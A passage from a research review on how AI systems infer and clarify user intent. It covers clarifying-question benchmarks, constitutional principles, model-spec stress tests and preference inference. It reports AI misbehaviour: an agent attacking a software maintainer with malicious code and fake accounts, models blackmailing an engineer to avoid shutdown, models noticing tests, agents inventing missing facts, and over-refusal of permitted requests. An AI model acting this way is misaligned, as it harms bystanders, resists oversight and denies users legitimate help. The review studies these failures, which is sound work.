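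Small error rates add up over several questions. If mistakes are independent, a user who answers 88.5% of questions correctly will get four in a row right only 61% of the time. On the JSON tasks, Socrates asked 5.6 questions on average. At the students' accuracy of 77.8%, only about a quarter of sessions would have no mistakes. SampleSy's questions about JSON data were harder, but it asked only 2.6 on average, so about a fifth of its sessions would have no mistakes. Much of the advantage of easier questions disappears if the system asks twice as many.

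A system that allows for wrong answers would lower the probability of the programs that contradict an answer instead of discarding them. If users answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, each answer should multiply the odds in favour of the programs that agree with it by nine. Each answer then provides at most 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits, of information. Identifying one of the 1,000 thresholds with near certainty would take at least 19 questions on average instead of ten.

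Repeating a question helps only if the user made a slip. One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output said 3. They had probably overlooked the instruction to start from 0 and might well have said 3 again if asked again. Fakhoury and colleagues also warn that people might not have noticed the error if the test had proposed 3.

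The users made mistakes more often on unusual inputs. This is a problem for the whole approach, because candidate programs tend to agree on ordinary inputs, so the inputs that distinguish them are often unusual. Users may never have thought about these cases and, as Le and colleagues found, may have no settled preference.

TiCoder lets users answer "undefined" when the function should not have to handle an input, such as a negative number for a square root function, and it then discards no programs. Fakhoury and colleagues also consider an option to skip a question essential in practice. "Either is fine" would be another useful answer, because it would show that the user accepts both behaviours. Forcing a choice creates a requirement that the user never had and may eliminate a program that was better in other respects.

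The number of bits a question yields also doesn't measure how much its answer matters. Suppose an agent is evenly divided about the order of two columns and 95% sure that it may delete a folder. The column question yields one bit and the deletion question only 0.29. But if a wrong deletion is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong column order, guessing about the deletion does 100 times as much expected harm (0.05 × 1,000 compared with 0.5 × 1). A system that picks questions by entropy alone would still ask about the columns first. Kobalczyk and colleagues' formula includes a penalty for asking each question, which they treat as constant in their experiments, but it has no term for the harm a wrong guess would do.

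### Behaviours that no candidate has

Clarifying questions can only help a system choose among the behaviours it has generated. Fakhoury and colleagues' tests with a simulated user show this limit. For each problem in the MBPP set, a model wrote 100 programs, and TiCoder asked up to five yes-or-no questions. The table shows the share of problems for which TiCoder's top program was correct, and the share for which at least one of the 100 programs was correct.

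| Model | No questions | One question | Five questions | At least one correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 67.1% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.9% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 84.8% |
| CodeGen-6B | 14.9% | 28.6% | 53.7% | 69.6% |

With GPT-4-32k, the first question brought most of the improvement, and after five questions the score was close to the limit set by the candidates. Newer models would start from higher scores. A test can eliminate a program because it is based on a misreading of the request or because it has a bug, so some of the improvement doesn't come from clarifying intent.

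*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* found that models often make the same assumption in every program they write. The limit is more serious in these cases, because no input distinguishes the programs and the system stops before it asks anything.

More varied candidates help somewhat. When Kobalczyk and colleagues told the model to propose a diverse and representative set of animals, the average estimated information per question rose from 0.46 to 0.57 with ten animals. With 30 animals, the instruction made little difference (0.58 compared with 0.60). For large pieces of software, though, Lahiri notes that writing enough complete programs to compare takes a lot of resources.

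A system can also look for unusual inputs instead of inputs on which programs give different outputs. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a user who turns "12 in" into "12" in a column that also contains "8 in" and "30 cm". Most programs that fit the example would turn "30 cm" into "30", so their outputs match. Grouping the inputs by form would still flag that row, because its unit is different. The user might want "30", a conversion to inches, or no number at all.

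Asking the user to type the output lets them describe a behaviour that is missing from the candidates, though it led to more mistakes in both user studies. Suppose the user wants "30 cm" converted to "11.8". If they type "11.8", none of the candidates fits, so the system has to look for a new kind of program. If the system instead asks whether "30 cm" should become "30", the user can say no, but the system still has to work out what they want. A multiple-choice question built only from the existing candidates would not offer the conversion.

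## When agents ask, and how much asking recovers

Methods for choosing a good question apply after a system has decided to ask one. An agent working alone on a long task has to make that decision itself, and every question it asks interrupts someone.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose an agent's best guess about a detail is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L, and a question that would settle the matter costs c. The agent should ask when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the question:

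(1 − p) × L > c.

If an agent's guess has a 95% chance of being right, a wrong guess wastes a 60-minute run, and a question takes five minutes of the user's time, the agent should guess, because guessing loses only three minutes on average. It should ask only if the chance of being right is below about 92%. But if a wrong guess would destroy ten hours of work, guessing at the same 95% loses 30 minutes on average, so the agent should ask.

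A long task can involve many such guesses. If there are 30 and they are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If one error is enough to waste the run, the expected loss is 47 minutes. Even so, no single question is worth asking, because settling one detail lowers the chance of failure only to 77% and saves less than a minute on average. Asking all 30 questions separately would take 150 minutes.

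The agent can instead list its 30 assumptions and ask the user to check them all at once. If this takes ten minutes and the user catches every error, it saves 37 minutes on average. If the user catches only four out of five errors, the chance of failure still falls to 26%, and the average saving is about 21 minutes. The benefit depends on errors wasting a lot of time. If the user could fix each one afterwards in two minutes, the expected loss would be only three minutes, less than the review takes.

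A single review also works badly when one answer determines what to ask next. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang and colleagues found that models often gathered more of the facts they needed when they spread a fixed number of questions over several turns. In their medical tasks, for example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate answers even when they collected every fact.

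### Removing details and letting agents ask

*LHAW* measures how much agents can recover by asking. It takes tasks that models could already do at least partly, and uses a language model to pick out important, hard-to-guess details to remove. In one task, the agent must calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version names both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet but omits any instruction to calculate.

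Agents then attempted each shortened task several times. The researchers called the missing detail *critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded and the outcomes varied, and *benign* if every attempt succeeded. They discarded requests that had turned into a different but complete task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34". Discarding these requests makes the scoring fairer, but it also removes the omissions that an agent is least likely to notice, so the results may overstate how much asking would recover in ordinary use.

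A language model played the user. It had the original request and a list of the removed details, and it answered only questions about those details. The table shows the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents use various software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Original tasks | Detail removed | Detail removed, could ask | Runs with a question | Questions per extra task solved |
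|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 7 |

Asking questions recovered 31 of the 53 points Opus 4.5 had lost. Nearly all of the gain came on tasks missing a critical detail, where its score rose from 14% to 70%. On tasks missing a divergent detail, it rose only from 73% to 77%. The researchers chose to leave a critical detail out of half of the 100 tasks, so the 47% doesn't estimate how often short requests fail in practice. The scores of 100% are partly due to selection, since the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each solved at least once.

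GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions. The extra questions were more useful on code repairs, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and went from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. On simulated office work, no model gained more than about seven points. Agents probably asked more often in all these tests than they would in normal use, because those that could ask were also told that the task "may be missing critical information".

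The researchers also changed what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described a supervisor who was waiting to answer questions, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. With the busy user, it asked fewer than half as many questions and still got about two thirds of the gain. It also asked about critical details more often than benign ones.

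A language model judging the questions criticized GPT-5.2 in 97% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked any, mostly for putting several in one message. The arithmetic of the 30 guesses suggests that asking several questions at once can help, provided the agent matches each answer to the right question.

### Results from newer agents

Newer models have replaced all five of these. In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. In some tasks the request is incomplete, as when a user asks the agent to attach a workout note to an email but has two such notes. In others the request is impossible as stated, or the agent needs the user's approval, for example, because a price has gone up.

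To pass, an agent had to complete the task and ask every necessary question. Opus 4.7 did best, passing 48.6% of all tasks and 50.0% of those where the only difficulty was an incomplete request. The researchers also varied what GPT-5.5 could learn from the user.

| What GPT-5.5 could learn | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user refused to answer | 12.8% |
| Answers to the questions it asked | 41.8% |
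| All the answers in advance | 78.1% |

Asking recovered 29 of the 65 points between the first and last rows, or 44%. Opus 4.5 recovered 58% of its loss in *LHAW*, but the difference doesn't mean that newer models are worse at asking, because the tasks are different and many in *AppWorld-UL* need several questions.

Agents asked all the necessary questions in the tasks they completed, but only 37% to 40% of them in the tasks they failed. The perfect rate in completed tasks is nearly inevitable, because the researchers designed the tasks so that agents would need the answers. Chen and colleagues found that some agents never noticed a problem, and others noticed it but invented the missing information. Some asked questions too vague to get a useful answer. Others got a good answer but then forgot part of the original request or applied the answer to the wrong question.

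### Noticing that something is missing

Agents can't apply the rule about costs to a gap they haven't noticed, and the deep research agents described earlier often gave no sign that anything was missing from a question. Wen and colleagues found that when the agents did notice a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking.

In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't mention the gap. This is probably because agents are more likely to notice large gaps, which do more damage, and not because stating an assumption makes an answer worse. Stating an assumption also lets the user see and correct it, a benefit the scores don't capture.

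Agents notice some kinds of gap more readily than others. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents asked more often when an instruction's target was vaguer, but possible damage to a shared system made little difference to how often they asked. The researchers think this is because a missing target suggests a specific question, such as which of three branches to delete, while danger alone does not. Missing restrictions may not suggest a question either, which would fit the earlier result that agents in *AM-Bench* rarely asked about them.

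How often an agent asks also depends heavily on the model and its harness. In the OpenCode harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode and 31.8% in Codex, possibly because Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking the user.

Some studies suggest that models detect more gaps than they mention. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models answered yes roughly 60% to 80% of the time. When they had to answer the question itself, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

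This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous. A model that answered yes every time would score 100% on the ambiguous questions without detecting any ambiguity. Asking a model to look for ambiguity may also make it more likely to report some.

Models can also tell that something is missing more easily than they can tell how much. On the logic puzzles in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, models answered that nothing was missing only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they guessed too low a number more than four times as often as too high. No model picked the right set of facts to ask about in more than 40% of the puzzles, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only modestly. They also tended to stop asking before they had enough information. An agent that asks one sensible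 question may therefore still lack much of the information it needs.

Better detection of missing information may not help much if a model uses the answers to its questions badly. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a detector that uses a model's internal states to identify when a conversation is still missing information. With the detector, success rates came within eight percentage points of those with a perfect detector, but they were not reliably higher than when the models responded as usual. They conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how models use a clarification.

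### The same information in pieces

An agent that asks questions gets its information in pieces, which can make the information less useful. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems, and split each one into short messages. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then supplies these facts over several turns.

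Fifteen models attempted each task ten times in each format. When they received all the pieces as a list, they scored 95% as well as with the original instruction. When they received the pieces one at a time, their scores fell by 39% on average. The scoring of these conversations was lenient, because a model could answer at every turn and succeeded as soon as one answer was right.

The models mostly became less consistent rather than less capable. The level reached by the best tenth of attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst tenths more than doubled. Models often gave a full answer too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then kept relying on that answer when new facts contradicted it. Even splitting an instruction into two messages caused the problem in the two models tested this way.

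Repeating the information helped only partly. The table gives GPT-4o's average scores on four of the tasks.

| How GPT-4o received the instruction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, repeating the earlier pieces each turn | 65.3 |
| One piece at a time, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 |

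In the last row, the final message to GPT-4o contained the same facts as the single message in the second row, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The earlier conversation, including its wrong answers, was still in the model's context. It therefore seems better for an agent to write the user's answers into a complete instruction and start a new conversation with it than to continue the old one.

These models date from early 2025 or before, but *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports the effect in newer ones too. It compares conversations in which a user clarifies, rejects or revises something with single messages that contain the same information. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversations got longer.

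The loss seems to be small when a newer model has all the answers before it starts. Given the answers as a separate list, GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the *AppWorld-UL* tasks, compared with 85.3% of the original tasks they were based on. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to splitting the information between the request and the list, and partly to extra steps their changes added to the tasks.

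### Training models to ask

Models may ask so rarely because training rewards them for answering. Su and Cardie argue that people who rate responses prefer useful answers, so models learn to hide their doubts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* makes a similar argument about rewards for completing tasks. Suppose an agent trains on tasks where nobody replies to questions, and it earns one point for a correct result. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while asking earns nothing. Guessing therefore always scores better in training, even if a wrong guess would be disastrous in real use.

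This explanation is plausible, but these studies did not test it by training otherwise identical models with different rewards. More direct evidence comes from attempts to train models to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) contains coding and database tasks, each with three to five missing pieces of information that an agent discovers only as it works. Its score, Ask-F1, combines *recall*, the share of the gaps that the agent asks about, with *precision*, the share of its questions that address a real gap. F1 conventionally means

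2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that covers all four gaps by asking 20 questions has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. One that asks four questions and covers three of the gaps scores 0.75. Reinforcement learning with a reward based on this score improved both recall and precision, and agents completed more tasks. Agents can therefore learn to judge when to ask, at least on tasks of this kind. But the score counts every gap equally and, like entropy, does not measure the harm a wrong guess could do.

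A model trained to notice missing information may still fail to act on it. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models better at both detecting missing information and declining to answer, but they still sometimes answered questions they had recognized as incomplete.

*Found in Conversation* (2026) presents a method for models to train themselves to handle instructions that arrive in pieces over several messages. The goal is to match the accuracy they reach when all the pieces come in one message. The paper covers five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

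Developers can also encourage useful questions without retraining the model by giving it the guidelines from *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* as standing instructions. For coding, the guidelines cover whether a function preserves the order of its input, a choice that "remove duplicates" leaves open. With this help, models could ask for whatever the user had left out, and after ten turns success rose by about 33 percentage points on incomplete coding tasks and 14 points on maths problems with missing information.

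## Short principles and long documents as instructions about conduct

A user who asks for a program can run it and check the output. Nobody has a list of correct answers for checking whether an AI system has followed a general instruction about its behaviour, such as "be honest" or "do what is best for people". The intended behaviour covers situations that no one has imagined, and people disagree about what the system should do in many of the others.

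### A wish for a rescue

There is an old argument that no short instruction of this kind can be safe. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes a chosen outcome more likely by resetting time when something else happens. A user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user sets the Pump to increase the mother's distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls out of a window and breaks her neck.

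Each added condition removes one bad outcome and leaves many others. The user also cares about the mother's health, her state of mind and the family dog, and some of these matter more to the user than others. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He grants that a finite message could describe every judgement a person would make, but expects it to be long.

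The wish fails partly because the Pump has no useful prior. "Get my mother out" sounds safe to us because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The Pump starts from the physical probability of each outcome, so the wish has to specify everything else.

Even when the user leaves out the same requirements, the harm also depends on how strongly the device favours greater distances. Suppose that without the Pump there is a 10% chance that a firefighter carries the mother 30 metres away, and a 0.1% chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. If the Pump multiplies each probability by the distance in metres, the rescue is still 30 times as likely as the explosion. If its multiplier doubles with every metre, the explosion becomes more than 10¹⁹ times as likely as the rescue.

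### Understanding a request and acting on it

Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should have made people who held such views more optimistic, because it usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said. He separates the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of making an AI system care about the outcomes that function rates highly. He thinks GPT-4 came close to solving the first problem, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and read its answer.

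Barnett was criticising researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. By Barnett's account, they replied that they had always expected advanced systems to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting a system to care about those values. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a note he added to his essay in 2024. He writes that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which bears on what a superintelligence would have to want, regardless of what it can predict or understand.

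Barnett concedes that MIRI never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values, and that GPT-4's good judgement does not show that it cares about those values. A year later he regretted his careless wording. Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

Much of the dispute goes away if one separates how complex a task is with a trained model from how complex it is without one. A program that judges outcomes as people do may have to be enormous if it starts from nothing, as Yudkowsky says, but may be short if it can call on a model that has learned from human writing. His essay allows for this when it says that a user could safely tell a genie who shared all their criteria to do "what I should wish for". The remaining dispute is whether a model that can work out what people want will reliably act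 on it.

Models can usually work out what an everyday request leaves unstated, although the earlier benchmarks found many unstated requirements that they miss. But a model can also correctly judge that an action is harmful and take it anyway. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

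People who agree about today's models may still disagree about stronger ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says most current models are "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about the future. The Outcome Pump thought experiment suggests one reason to worry, since an omission from an instruction that is harmless under a weak search can be fatal under a strong one.

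### Training on one principle

If a model already knows roughly what people value, a developer might train it with a very short instruction that refers to that knowledge. Kundu, Bai and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). In constitutional AI, a language model reads two responses to a question and picks the better one according to a written principle. Developers use many such choices to train a *preference model* that scores responses. Another model then learns by reinforcement learning to write responses that score well.

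The researchers compared two sets of principles. The specific set had four principles for each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. The general set had nine wordings of the question of which response was best for humanity. In the cleanest comparison, the researchers trained one preference model with each set, using the same questions and the same pairs of responses, so only the principles differed. They then tested both models on nine collections of questions, most with 1,000 items. Each question had a harmless answer and a risky one.

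With 175 billion parameters, the preference model trained on the general principle did only slightly worse on average than the one trained on specific principles. It did worst on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principle seemed to work only at the largest size, and failed with 52 billion parameters. One would expect this if a short instruction depends on the reader's knowledge to fill it in.

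The researchers also trained complete assistants, one of them on the general principle together with human judgements of helpfulness. People who chatted with it found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless as an assistant trained on a conventional list of principles against harmful content. Another, trained on the general principle without the helpfulness data, became evasive after about 250 training steps. An assistant that refuses everything can look harmless, and the principle was not explicit enough that humanity is better off with useful answers.

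The researchers told the model more than the phrase "one principle" suggests. Several of the nine wordings are about whether the AI puts humanity ahead of its own interests, which comes close to naming the traits in the test. The researchers also generated 97,706 training questions, starting from the five traits, and the helpful assistant needed as many human comparisons. These questions and comparisons carry information about the intended behaviour too. The trait tests measured what the models said about power and survival, and a model can deny any interest in power and still act badly when it has tools.

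In one case, the model also defaulted to political neutrality, though none of the nine wordings mentions it. When asked whether it would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", the helpful assistant answered that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues. Many people would approve of this default, but others could read "best for humanity" as a reason to take a side.

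Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem", because the principle's meaning then depends on the training data and will vary with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a bias towards the views best represented in the data may be hard to detect before the system is in use. More specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, so Kundu and colleagues recommend using both general and specific principles.

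### Long documents and the conflicts inside them

Developers now write much longer texts. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should act and why, and OpenAI's Model Spec combines broad principles with detailed rules and examples. A longer text can rule out more unwanted behaviours, but its principles can also conflict. If one principle requires the model to help with a request and another forbids it, no response can satisfy both. The number of possible conflicts between pairs of principles grows faster than the number of principles, since 20 principles form 190 pairs and 100 form 4,950.

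Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such conflicts systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a choice between the two values. In one request, a user who presents to the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Variants that favoured one value or the other brought the total to over 410,000 requests.

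Twelve models from four companies answered them. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The measure of disagreement on a request is

D = max(SD₁, SD₂),

where SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the first and second value. Zhang and colleagues counted D ≥ 1.5 as high, which requires at least two models to differ by three points or more. Six models scoring 6 and six scoring 3 would reach the threshold. So would eleven scoring 6 and one scoring 0, so a single odd model can be enough.

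To connect disagreement with a document, the researchers gave the full Model Spec and the answers of five OpenAI models to three judges: Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or could not tell. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests.

| Requests | All five answers passed | All five answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
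| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five quite different answers all fail, the fault probably lies in the document. They often found a conflict between the principle "assume best intentions" and the restrictions on dangerous content. If a request has both a research use and a harmful one, a model breaks one rule by answering and the other by refusing. Another case was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One answer stressed fairness and another stressed the market, and both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view, though there may be no neutral position to take.

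Different answers can also all pass. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. Zhang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the document has too little detail. They are right if OpenAI wants the fuller answer, but if it would accept either, the missing detail does no harm. Only OpenAI can say which is the case, just as only a user can say which duplicates to remove.

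The judges interpreted the Model Spec differently. On average, any two of them agreed on about 72% of answers. Given how often each judge failed an answer, they would have agreed on about 52% by chance, so they achieved 42% of the possible improvement over chance, a measure called Fleiss' kappa. In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it stated nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories seemed to breach the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy.

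A test based on disagreement misses errors that every model makes. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation because the Model Spec says no topic is off limits and gives a similar example in which the model should help a tobacco company. Comparing the models' answers would not have flagged the refusals, just as comparing agents would not have flagged a leak when they all exposed the same sensitive data.

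The table also doesn't show whether a failure comes from a gap in the document or from disobedience, because models can all break a clear rule that their training taught badly. Since the researchers designed the requests to be difficult, the percentages do not estimate how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use. The method is better suited to finding passages that need work. Zhang and colleagues suggest sharper definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of unusual cases, although every addition can conflict with existing text.

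### Teaching reasons as well as actions

People who know why a rule exists can often apply it to cases it does not mention. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons also help language models do this. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and models from several companies sometimes did. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three such tests after different kinds of training.

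| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas where the model acts well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas where it acts well and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Examples of good actions can fit several different rules, a problem familiar from programming by example. A transcript in which an AI declines to sabotage a competitor fits the rule "don't harm others to reach your goals", but it also fits "don't sabotage competitors" and "ignore temptations in stories about office email". These rules prescribe the same action in most of the training dilemmas but differ elsewhere. An explanation of the AI's choice gives the model being trained evidence about which rule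 to learn.

The last row supports this account. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the model had no demonstration of the right action to copy. Training on this data also improved results on a separate, broader set of automated audits, while training on near-copies of the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

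However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasons. To get the more thoughtful transcripts, the researchers told the model that wrote them to value honesty and established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that last step, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation.

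Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, none of which targeted the blackmail test. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Language models wrote all this material, so it can't contain more information about what Anthropic wants than the constitution does, except for what the researchers added through their prompts and their choice among versions. But it can change the model's prior, so that the constitution affects behaviour in situations it never mentions.

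Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best after many attempts, mostly on mid-sized and small models, and acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful actions in other situations. They also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully made the constitution's values the model's own.

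It is also becoming harder to check whether a model acts on the reasons it has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasons in Kutasov's training data were explanations addressed to a reader, and a model could learn to produce good explanations without using them to decide what to do.

Results look better for failures that are understood well enough to have a benchmark. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic notes that the researchers did not test whether the gains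 survive extensive further training on other tasks. The agents could use benchmark scores to improve their methods, but no benchmark exists for "best for humanity".

### Inferring goals from behaviour

A system might avoid written principles and work out what people want by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to do this by looking for the reward function that best explains someone's actions. But people make mistakes, so the system also has to work out which actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a system can't determine this from behaviour, even if it prefers simple explanations.

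They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a *policy* π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation. The system sees only the policy, and any pair with p(R) = π explains it perfectly. Suppose Dana buys lottery tickets every week. At least five explanations fit:

| What Dana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| More money | Sensibly, except that she overestimates her chance of winning |
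| Nothing | She follows a fixed list of actions |
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the least rewarding action |
| Less money | As in the first row, but she pursues the opposite of what she wants |

For the last row, define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats any reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

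(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Watching Dana in new situations doesn't help tell the five explanations apart, because they all predict the same action in every situation. In program synthesis terms, they have no distinguishing input. But an assistant that accepts the first explanation would warn her about the odds, while one that accepts the last would help her lose money faster.

The usual remedy is to prefer the shortest explanation, as the shortest-program rule does with programs. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Dana's policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of that policy. The explanations in the three middle rows consist of little more than that description and a short formula, so they are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

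They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation in the first row is longer, because it has to specify how strong each of Dana's biases is and when it applies. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the sensible explanation were short, the reversed one would be about as short, since it adds only two minus signs. A difference of a few bits could still make one explanation much more probable than the other, but that difference depends on the programming language, and the theorem does not ensure that it favours the right explanation.

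Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a system needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about what people want or how they err that observation alone can't supply. Humans constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. One might be that people usually prefer more money to less, which would exclude the last row. Another might be that people choose better when a decision is easy and they have time to think. With enough such assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann hope, data could settle the rest.

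Asking Dana what she wants also requires an assumption. Her reply is another action that all five explanations can account for, so it is evidence of what she wants only if the system assumes that people usually describe their wishes truthfully. The methods for interpreting instructions and choosing questions rely on similar assumptions, for instance that designers tend to write rewards that work in the situations they have in mind.

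Language models can learn many of these assumptions from text, because people often write about what others want and where they go wrong. A model can predict that most people would say Dana misjudges the odds, which may help explain the good sense that Barnett saw in GPT-4. Treating that prediction as the truth about Dana is still a normative assumption, and people do not all make the same one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions. So a developer who relies on a model's learned judgement still has to decide whose judgement the model should follow when people disagree.
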